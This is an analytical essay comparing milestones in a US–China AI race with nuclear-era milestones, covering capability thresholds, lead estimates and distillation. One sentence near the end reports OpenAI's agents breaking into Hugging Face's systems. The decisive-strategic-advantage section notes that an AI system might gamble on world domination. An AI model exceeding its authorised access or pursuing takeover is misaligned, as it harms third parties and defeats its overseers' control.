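# Which milestone decides who leads an AI race

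## What a lead is, and what nuclear parity changed

In an AI race, states or firms compete to build more capable artificial intelligence than their rivals, or to put it to use sooner. The main rival states are the United States and China. The rival firms include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. People who follow the race usually measure a lead in months or years. The figure depends on which milestone they have in mind, and different milestones can give very different leads for the same two rivals on the same day.

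The nuclear arms race is the standard comparison. The United States exploded an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but got very little out of the Soviet Union in that time. Relations between the two countries took their lasting form much later, with deliverable parity, when each could deliver enough weapons to destroy the other even if the other struck first. The first explosion was therefore the wrong milestone for timing the race.

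The milestone that decides who leads an AI race might be the first model past some threshold of ability, the point at which AI systems take over AI research, wide use of AI across an economy, or its use in armed forces and ministries. Comparing these milestones requires a few exact terms and a standard to judge them by, and the nuclear case can supply the standard.

### Milestones, leads and gaps

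A milestone is a datable event or state that each rival in a race can reach, such as a first test or a given level of use. A lead is the time between the leader's and the follower's reaching the same milestone:

L = (date the follower reaches the milestone) − (date the leader reaches it)

If the supposed follower reaches the milestone first, L is negative. L is unknown until the follower reaches it, so any lead stated before then is a forecast. American planners made a poor forecast in 1948. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, they assumed in a plan named Bushwacker, written for an imagined war in 1952, that the Soviet Union would still have no atomic bomb. That implied a lead of more than six years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

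A capability gap is the difference between what the two sides' systems can do on one date, measured in test points, percentages or tasks. Converting a gap into a lead, which is measured in time, requires a rate of progress. Suppose the leader's best system scores 100 on some index, the follower's scores 92.5, and scores rise by 15 points a year. The follower needs 7.5 ÷ 15 = 0.5 years to reach 100, so the 7.5-point gap is a lead of six months.

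That calculation uses the follower's rate of improvement. If the follower gains only 10 points a year, closing the same 7.5-point gap takes nine months. If both sides speed up to 30 points a year, closing it takes three months, and a steady six-month lead becomes a gap of 15 points. The gap in points can therefore grow while the lead in time stays constant or even shrinks. Neither number shows whether the score matters.

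### Four years of monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For this milestone L is four years, one month and 13 days, and throughout that time only the United States had the bomb.

Early on, the United States hardly had it either. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, lists 6 American warheads in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948, 235 in 1949 and 369 in 1950. These figures may overstate the arsenal in the first years, since in April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for only seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. In American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), an eyewitness describes President Truman looking "grim and gray" that year as he learned the true state of the stockpile. The estimated requirement was about four hundred bombs. On Gartner's figures, the United States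 passed that number only in 1951, two years after its monopoly ended. Norris, Cochran and Arkin record that American plants began making the first mass-produced bomb in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

Suitable aircraft were as scarce as the bombs. The early weapons weighed about four tons, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. Forty-six of these existed at the end of the war, and 23 were still operational at the end of 1946. Jacob Battle gives a figure of 22 for 1947. By then demobilization had cut Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber command, to half its strength, and it had no access to the bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission guarded closely. The B-36, an intercontinental bomber, began to arrive in 1948, but Strategic Air Command did not fully deploy it until 1951. Planners also had so little intelligence on the Soviet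 Union that their first war plans were general. A later plan named 123 target areas, but the air force had the material to strike only 60 of them.

The Soviet Union showed little sign of submission in these years. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union closed the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, putting some two million people at risk of starvation. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air. Truman also approved sending B-29s to Britain, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* describes those aircraft as non-nuclear.

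The monopoly may still have had some effect. Strategists distinguish deterring a rival (keeping it from doing something) from compelling it (making it do something or undo what it has done). American officials believed the bomb was a deterrent. In 1950 the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which set out American strategy for the Cold War, credited atomic superiority, together with the wider potential of the United States and its allies, with holding back Soviet aggression. Nobody can know what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had not had the bomb, so this belief can't be tested. Compulsion is easier to judge, because the Soviet Union kept policies that Washington openly wanted it to change.

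### Too few bombs, or no wish to use them

Many accounts of why the United States gained so little from its atomic monopoly stress that it lacked the means, and the best evidence for this comes from the American military. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Harmon completed the report behind the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*. The committee based its analysis on the war plan then in force, which called for atomic attacks on 70 target areas over about 30 days. It assumed that every bomb would reach its target and left the likelihood of that to a separate study.

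Even on this generous assumption, the committee estimated that the attacks would temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The attacks alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and for most Soviet people they would confirm what the government had told them about foreign powers and increase the will to fight. The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East "would not be seriously impaired", though it would weaken later as fuel ran short. The committee still called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly and saw great advantage in using it early. But it saw the bomb as one element in a long war, and a country gains limited leverage by threatening to start such a war.

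Other accounts emphasize that American leaders were unwilling to exploit their nuclear advantage. According to a CrimeReads article on Truman and the bomb, the president was firmly against anyone's using atomic weapons again, and almost three years after Hiroshima his government had still not defined the circumstances in which it would use them. In a 1950 paper, the National Security Council wrote that the country was "not prepared to threaten" Moscow with its atomic superiority to extract agreements. The Council considered preventive war and rejected it, writing that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that responsibility for one would be morally corrosive. It also held that the United States could go to war only in reaction to aggression so clear that the overwhelming majority of its people would support the response.

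The drafters also gave the other reason. They did not expect the Kremlin to capitulate after an atomic blow, and they thought it could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. The same officials, in the same chapter, thus cited both a lack of means and a lack of will. It is hard to see how a historian could cleanly separate the two for the years before 1950, because having more bombs might have tempted a president to make threats, and greater willingness to threaten might have led him to build bombs faster.

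The early 1950s offer a little evidence about why the United States held back. Gartner counts 549 active strategic weapons in the American arsenal in 1951, and the arsenal kept growing fast while the Soviet Union could still do little direct harm to American territory. Yet the United States sent the Soviet Union no ultimatum. A shortage of bombs explains that restraint less well with each year, which leaves moral scruples, fear for Western Europe, or both. In either case, the first test alone did not put the United States in a position to dictate terms.

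### When the Soviet Union caught up

After August 1949 the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb but few ways to use it against the United States. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a memorandum in which Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington noted that refuelling bombers in the air, a simple and proven technique, would let Moscow launch atomic attacks on the United States. He wanted a retaliatory force that could survive such an attack. *NSC 68* named 1954 as the year in which the situation might become disastrous if American programs did not change. In 1952 American analysts still judged that Soviet fission bombs could do extremely serious damage, but not on the scale of an American reply, and they expected a Soviet hydrogen bomb to change that.

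Soviet bombers with the range to reach the United States entered service in the mid-1950s. In August 1957 the Soviet Union flew a missile over intercontinental range, more than a year before the United States did. But the first Soviet missiles stood on exposed launch pads and took hours to prepare, so an American first strike might have destroyed most of them.

The date at which Soviet forces could survive such a strike is harder to fix, because no explosion or test flight marks it. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, writes that only the United States had mature nuclear forces during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The Soviet Union put large numbers of missiles into hardened silos and began regular patrols by modern missile submarines in the second half of the 1960s. The middle to late 1960s is a fair estimate, give or take a few years.

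Equal numbers of warheads came last, in the late 1970s, when most estimates have the Soviet total passing the American one. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, by Norris's count. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) puts the world total at more than 70,000 at its peak in 1986. Countries other than the two superpowers have built about 3 percent of the roughly 125,000 warheads ever made, which is fewer than 4,000. Even if the United States had still held its record number in 1986, the Soviet Union would have had about 35,000, more than the United States ever had.

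The formula for L then gives a different lead for each milestone. Only the dates of the first tests and the missile flights are firm.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Bombers able to reach the other's homeland | about 1948, from bases abroad | about 1955 | about 7 years |
| First missile flight over intercontinental range | November 1958 | August 1957 | minus 1 year 3 months |
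| A force able to survive a first strike and answer it | about 1960 | middle to late 1960s | 5 to 8 years |
| A stockpile of 31,255 warheads | 1967 | by 1986 at the latest | up to 19 years |

The table compares the same two countries in the same technology. The longest lead, in warheads, was of doubtful use because by the time the American stockpile peaked, the Soviet Union was already acquiring the ability to retaliate whatever the United States did.

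### Equal numbers and assured retaliation

People often use "parity" for two conditions that need not occur together. Numerical parity means the two sides have about the same number of weapons. Assured retaliation means a country can absorb its rival's best attack and still destroy the rival.

A simple inequality separates them. Let N be the number of weapons a country has, s the share that would survive a first strike, p the share of the survivors that would get through to their targets, and D the number of arriving weapons that would destroy the attacker. The country has assured retaliation when

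N × s × p ≥ D

The condition for assured retaliation does not include the attacker's own stockpile. If a country has 1,000 weapons, a fifth of them would survive an attack, and half of the survivors would get through, then 100 weapons reach the attacker. If 100 are enough to destroy the attacker, the country has assured retaliation even against a rival with 10,000. A country that matches its rival at 10,000 weapons but keeps them all at a few airfields, which the rival can destroy in a morning, has numerical parity but no assured retaliation, because s, the share that would survive, is close to zero.

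Deterrence theorists such as Bernard Brodie, Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz argued that assured retaliation left surplus weapons with no usable advantage. Once each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, neither could hope to win a nuclear war. Norris's history fits this reading. The United States kept looking for safety in the next improvement, whether the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer range or better accuracy. The Soviet Union eventually matched each one, and Norris judges that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it. He quotes Chester Barnard, who in 1950 called the belief in security through technical superiority "a most deadly illusion".

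Matthew Kroenig is the best-known recent defender of the view that superiority continued to matter. He argues that the side that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can run a higher risk of one in a crisis, and that the other side knows this and gives way sooner. The inequality allows for this because s is not a constant. A rival with more weapons, or more accurate ones, destroys more of the other side's force on the ground. A president may care whether 20 warheads or 200 would get through, even if he regards both as catastrophes.

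The National Security Council's *NSC 68* also treated the balance as important, but it held that the Soviet Union could gain from its bomb before drawing level. It argued that a first atomic capability, added to large conventional forces, already gave Moscow "great coercive power" and made its victims less willing to risk war by resisting. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Paul Nitze, who led the drafting, describes the related fear that the bomb had emboldened the Kremlin to take larger risks and so had raised the odds of an accidental war.

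Both sides of the debate over nuclear superiority cite the Cuban missile crisis. Those who believe in superiority point out that the United States had a far stronger nuclear force in 1962 and that the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Deterrence theorists answer that President Kennedy, despite this advantage, chose not to bomb the missile sites and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, because he would not accept even a few Soviet warheads hitting American cities. There have been few such crises, and each outcome has many possible causes, so the evidence will probably not settle the debate.

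The underlying disagreement is about s. If a country can keep enough of its force safe at a reasonable price, the deterrence theorists are mostly right. If a rival can keep driving s down, the contest never quite ends. American officials worried about this in 1979 and 1980, when they called it essential to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the Nevada and Utah deserts so that the Soviets could not find them to strike them. Norris regards that number, like most others in the arms race, as arbitrary. Whether advanced AI could prevent nuclear retaliation by finding submarines and mobile launchers is also a question about s.

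Neither camp thinks that equal numbers in themselves did much, and both accept that a country without a survivable force is far worse off than one that has it. They disagree about how much an advantage is worth once a country has such a force, and the deterrence theorists seem to have the stronger argument. By the late 1960s the United States had held a large numerical advantage for some twenty years, and it is hard to name a major Soviet concession that the advantage secured, unless one counts Cuba.

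### Four tests for a decisive milestone

A decisive milestone is one that settles what one rival can impose on the other. The nuclear case suggests four tests for it.

1. It changes what its holder can do to a rival.
2. The rival cannot soon cancel it, whether by reaching the same milestone or by some other means.
3. Both sides can tell when one of them has reached it.
4. Gains beyond it matter much less than reaching it did.

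The first atomic test does badly on most of these. It let the United States destroy two Japanese cities within a month, but not disarm or coerce the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could cancel much of the advantage from the start by threatening Western Europe in return, and four years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Further gains also mattered a great deal, because a country with 369 bombs and the aircraft to carry them is in a different position from a country with six.

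The explosion scores well only on visibility, and even then people can refuse to believe the evidence. American air samples confirmed the Soviet test of August 1949. Wolk (2000), in *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, recounts that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson nevertheless preferred for a while to believe that a laboratory accident had caused the explosion. Truman accepted the finding. Visibility matters because an advantage cannot deter or compel a rival that does not believe in it.

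Deliverable parity is a much better milestone. Once the Soviet Union had an assured ability to retaliate, the United States could no longer attack it and expect to survive as a society. The Soviet Union had already faced the same constraint for years. Despite heavy spending on accuracy and missile defense, neither side found a way to eliminate the other's ability to retaliate. Deterrence theorists hold that gains beyond that point changed little, while Kroenig holds that they made some difference at the margin.

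Neither government behaved as if further gains had stopped mattering. According to Kristensen and Norris, the United States built 53 percent of all the warheads ever made, and the Soviet Union and Russia built 44 percent. The world total kept rising for some twenty years after both sides could retaliate. Norris attributes the American buildup largely to rivalry among the armed services, faith in technical superiority, and an idea of deterrence flexible enough to justify any purchase. In the 1950s, an army general told Congress that his service alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. But spending is a poor guide to the fourth test, which concerns what a further gain lets one side impose on the other.

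Deliverable parity is weakest on visibility, because it arrived gradually and nobody could have named the day. At the end of the 1950s, many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor when the United States was well ahead. Both governments had a fairly common picture of the balance only later, when they could count silos by satellite and treaties required each side to leave them in view. Deliverable parity thus settled far more than the event that everyone could date, but had no clear date itself. The same may be true of AI, where a model's release is easy to date but its effect on an army or an economy is not.

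Nuclear dates may be a bad guide to AI in one respect. Years of industrial work separated the first bomb from a useful stock of bombs, whereas a developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as it has chips for. The time between inventing an AI system and having it in quantity could therefore be very short, which makes an early milestone a more serious candidate for deciding who leads than the first atomic test was. The developer would still need to do more than run many copies to change what a rival must put up with.

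### Decisive strategic advantage, for states and for firms

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as one depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

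That makes it a narrower idea than a decisive milestone, which can settle a contest by preventing domination as well as by enabling it. Deliverable parity was decisive by the four tests, and it left neither superpower able to dominate the other.

In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter about decisive strategic advantage discussed whether the United States had one in 1945. Joshua Fox thought it may have, because it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs and quickly building more. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would more likely have led it to send its army across the rest of Europe. The Harmon committee's estimates, which assume a much larger attack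 than was possible in 1945, support this reply. A third participant observed that a government would probably decline a gamble with even odds of world domination and ruin, but an AI system with a different attitude to risk might accept it.

KatjaGrace also argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world by that route, a small group inside the bomb project could hardly have done so. In an AI race the rivals may be states or firms, and a lead for one is not automatically a lead for the other. If two American firms are level and six months ahead of the best Chinese firm, the United States has a six-month lead, but neither firm has a lead at home. Firms also lack the means of force that states have. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher in the same discussion, thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with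 seizing everyone else's. What a milestone lets its holder do therefore depends on whether the holder is a government, a company that a government can command, or a company acting alone.

There may also be no single decisive milestone in AI. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) argues that lasting dominance would come from feedback among capability, deployment and investment, rather than from a single technological measure crossing a threshold. In his model, the change to watch for is from a regime in which followers tend to catch up to one in which even a modest lead keeps growing. Entering the second regime could count as a milestone under the definition used here, but both sides might have trouble recognizing it at the time.

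## The first model past a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability for an AI model, such as being able to break into a simulated company network without help. Laboratories and governments set thresholds mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold is also an obvious milestone for a race, because one developer reaches it first and the public usually learns roughly when.

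The argument that this date decides the race has three premises:

1. The leader gains an ability that the follower lacks.
2. The leader can use the ability before the follower has it too.
3. What the leader does with it still matters after the follower has caught up.

If all three premises are true, a lead of a few months could have permanent results. The American atomic monopoly fits only the first premise well. But AI developers do not have to wait years for a usable stockpile, so they might make better use of a shorter lead. Cyber attack is a good field for testing this, because AI models passed two well-documented thresholds there in 2026.

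### Two cyber thresholds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network named "The Last Ones" for AI models to attack. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

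Ten attempts give only a rough date for such a crossing. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, so an earlier model might have had the ability without AISI seeing it. The date also depends on the tester's budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had completed before.

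OpenAI describes its threshold in words instead of building it into a test. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first model to have reached it.

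OpenAI's evidence came partly from a benchmark on turning known flaws into working attacks, where Astra scored 100 percent. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file, and it turned an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control.

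The level has no fixed pass mark, so someone has to judge what counts as "many" systems and how hardened they must be, and OpenAI made that judgement about its own model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses its levels to decide what safeguards a model needs, which is a narrower purpose than timing a race. The company does not release a model at the lower "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and at "Critical" it must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI therefore drew the "Critical" line where a model becomes dangerous to develop without safeguards, which may be well short of where it changes the balance between two states.

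### What the leader gains

The leader does gain an advantage in capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested models on 285 difficult hacking challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, solved an estimated 32 percent.

How much this adds to a state's power is less clear. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the simulated network at the start, included no active defenders, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The evidence on Astra goes further because the browser and operating system were hardened. But attacking a power grid or military command also requires a way in, knowledge of its equipment, and enough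 time inside undetected.

Both governments also already employ skilled hackers. AISI compares what Mythos Preview did with work that takes human professionals days, so a state that crosses this threshold can do faster, and in greater volume, what it could already do. A large increase in volume might amount to a new kind of power, but neither evaluation measured that.

### The American lead in months

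Whether the leader can use an ability in time depends on how long the follower takes to develop it too. Most published estimates put the United States' lead over China at between four and nine months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap between American and Chinese models on each day by finding how long ago the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023.

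CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind American models, because it performed like GPT-5 on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished. DeepSeek's own results suggested that it matched American models released two months earlier. The choice of tests alone accounted for the six-month difference between these estimates. CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not pick those that favored American models.

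The UK institute's estimate for cyber tasks is lower. According to NDTV, the institute found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Closed models are those whose developers don't release the trained files. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them.

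Estimates from late 2026 fall in the same range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests the gap could reach nine months as China loses access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a gap of six and a half months and quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former chief AI adviser, as saying six to nine.

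| Estimate | Time of the data | Models compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | best released model of each country | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and released American models | about 8 months |
| AISI, reported by NDTV | 2026 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch, reported by Tom's Hardware | late 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
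| 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | best models of each country | about 6.5 months |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch and CAISI use similar statistical methods and some of the same public tests, and everyone relies on release dates.

These figures also measure a completed lead on an old milestone, the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. For a threshold that only the leader has passed, L is still a forecast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a post on a personal blog, calculated both kinds of lead for Kimi K3, which the Chinese firm Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index by the backward-looking measure. But the overall Chinese trend would not reach the estimated score of Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. The trends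 of the two fastest Chinese firms implied a gap of just under nine months. These are extrapolations from a few data points, and the blogger had to estimate both models' scores. Still, in late 2026, more than half a year after the Mythos Preview announcement, 80,000 Hours was expecting a Chinese equal to Mythos only "within months".

The lead also varies by task. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 drew wide attention in June 2026 by matching models such as Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps. Opus 4.8 was then less than a month old, by scaling01's dates. A threshold in agentic coding could therefore give a much shorter lead than one in mathematics or abstract reasoning.

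### Small percentages and long leads

Press reports often state the gap as a percentage, which can make the two countries look almost equal. Stanford's 2026 AI Index gave 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the gap at an average of 10 to 15 percent over the preceding 12 months, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. China Daily, a state newspaper, put it at around 3 percent on 9 October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). If the lead in time had shrunk in proportion, it would have fallen from seven months to two or less. Of the estimates of that lead, only the UK institute's shows a clear narrowing, and that narrowing is much smaller.

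The main reason is that most tests have a ceiling of 100 percent. CAISI's statistical model shows how this hides a difference in ability. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. The same difference in ability produces a gap of under four percentage points on an easy task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 96 percent of the time, because GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.7 percent of the time.

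CAISI's results follow this pattern. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, and were three points apart on another, at 99 and 96 percent. On a test of abstract reasoning with unpublished questions, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent and DeepSeek's model scored 46. An average made up mostly of easy tests will make two models look nearly equal, however many months apart they are.

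Indexes without a ceiling have a different problem. Their zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage gap between two scores can mislead. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points, or less than 6 percent of the higher score. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate the gap equals seven and a half months of progress. If the leader's score rises to 200 and the follower stays seven and a half months behind, the gap will fall to 4.4 percent.

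Percentage gaps also change sharply with each release and each change of test. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another index, by the firm Artificial Analysis. That is a gap of 28 percent, seven weeks after China Daily reported one of 3 percent. The two figures come from different measures, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests. American firms had also released stronger models.

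Converting points into time adds uncertainty. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, that would be almost seven months. Matching models by date instead gave four months, or six under a stricter rule for when two scores count as equal. A reported change of a month or two in the lead may therefore reflect only the method.

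### What release dates hide

A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Let h be the time each side waits between having a model and releasing it. The lead by internal date is then

L(internal) = L(release) + h(leader) − h(follower)

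If both sides wait equally long to release finished models, release dates measure the lead correctly. A writer in ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, believes that American laboratories wait longer and adds two months to the American lead to account for this. That would raise Epoch's figure from seven months to nine. The two months are a personal estimate, and outsiders have little direct evidence of when Chinese laboratories finish their models.

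A follower can appear to catch up when the leader waits longer to release its models. If American firms hold back their newest models for safety tests, public rankings compare each new Chinese model with an older American one, even if the gap between the laboratories' best models hasn't changed. The scaling01 post suggests that this partly explains Kimi K3's apparent success in July. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release that summer to strengthen safeguards, which offers some support for this explanation.

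Even a release date may be the wrong date to use for a cyber threshold. OpenAI planned to offer Astra to the public but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and later to vetted defenders. A ranking of public models gives little idea of what people with that restricted access can do.

### Drafting behind the leader

The lead would probably be longer if China could not benefit from the leader's work. Distillation gets the most attention. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes it as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but it is adversarial when a rival does it without permission. Followers can also copy the leader's proven methods, or buy training materials a few months later at a much lower price. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing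 AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, would be a more direct way to catch up.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, has estimated how much distillation shrinks the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the finding that leading American laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI performance has grown with computing power, this should put the United States about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving about 6.5, which is close to the measured lead.

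A simplified version of the conversion from computing power to time shows what the 13 months depend on. If the leader has k times the follower's computing power, and the effective computing power behind the best models grows by a factor of g each year, the follower needs

L = ln k ÷ ln g years

to reach the leader's present level. With k = 16, a lead of 13 months implies that g is about 13. If g were 30, the lead would be only ten months. The logarithm also means that large changes in computing power have modest effects. Halving the American advantage from 16 times to eight would shorten a 13-month lead by a quarter, to just under ten.

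The evidence for the share that distillation recovers is thin. ChinaTalk calls it useful but scarce, and cites experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model in January 2025, in which smaller models improved after training on R1's outputs. These experiments can't show how many months distillation saves at the frontier. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its written reasoning, while a Chinese firm that distills an American model usually can't see the full reasoning and has to evade access controls. The firm also wants to improve a large model that is already strong, which may have less to gain than a small one.

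The match with the measured lead is also weak evidence, because different assumptions produce the same 6.5 months. The American advantage could be worth 13 months, with distillation recovering half, or nine months, with distillation recovering 2.5. The advantage might be smaller if, for instance, Chinese laboratories get more out of each chip. The ChinaTalk author doubts this, and thinks that all forms of drafting together recover somewhat more than 6.5 months.

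Recent countermeasures may provide a better test. Anthropic reports early evidence that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences hold and IFP is right, the American lead should begin to grow towards 13 months. Tom's Hardware's figure of nine months would be a step in that direction, but China is also losing access to rented chips, so it would be hard to separate the two causes. Anthropic also expects distillers to find ways around its defences, and outsiders can still see many of its models' actions when they write code. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and has publicly argued for making it harder for them to catch up, which would benefit it.

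Drafting also limits what the leader can gain by going first. Rivals can start learning from a model once it is on public sale. Waiting longer to release it would deny them that material, so the ChinaTalk author thinks delays might preserve the true American lead or even widen it. But the leader would lose months of sales and wide use.

### Weeks between firms

On Epoch's index, the lead among American firms has changed hands after a median of about seven weeks, while the gap between the two countries has averaged seven months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so it is not certain that the lead really changed.

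The gap between firms was almost as short at the AISI threshold. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. CAISI's report of 1 May included scores for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI had apparently reached this level less than a month after Anthropic's announcement.

A firm that wants to exploit a new capability while no rival has it will have little time even to test the model properly if its lead is only a few weeks. A government with access to several firms is in a better position, because if one firm pauses or refuses to cooperate, another will soon have a similar model and the country will keep its lead.

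### Whether the advantage lasts

A seven-month lead is long enough to mount a cyber campaign with a finished model, but the leader will spend part of that time on safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back certain larger training runs until 28 August. A government that took over a model before release could skip some of this work, but it would risk losing control of the model.

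How much of the leader's advantage lasts after the follower catches up depends on how the leader used the time. Stolen plans remain useful, and secret access to a network lasts until someone discovers it. A method of attack is less durable, because it stops working once the software's maker repairs the flaw. Astra found two unknown flaws during its V8 test, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers, as responsible developers do. Since people in both countries use much of the same software, such repairs protect the rival too. The most lasting benefit may be defensive. If the leader uses its months to find and repair the worst flaws in its own banks and power stations, the follower's equivalent model will have fewer easy targets.

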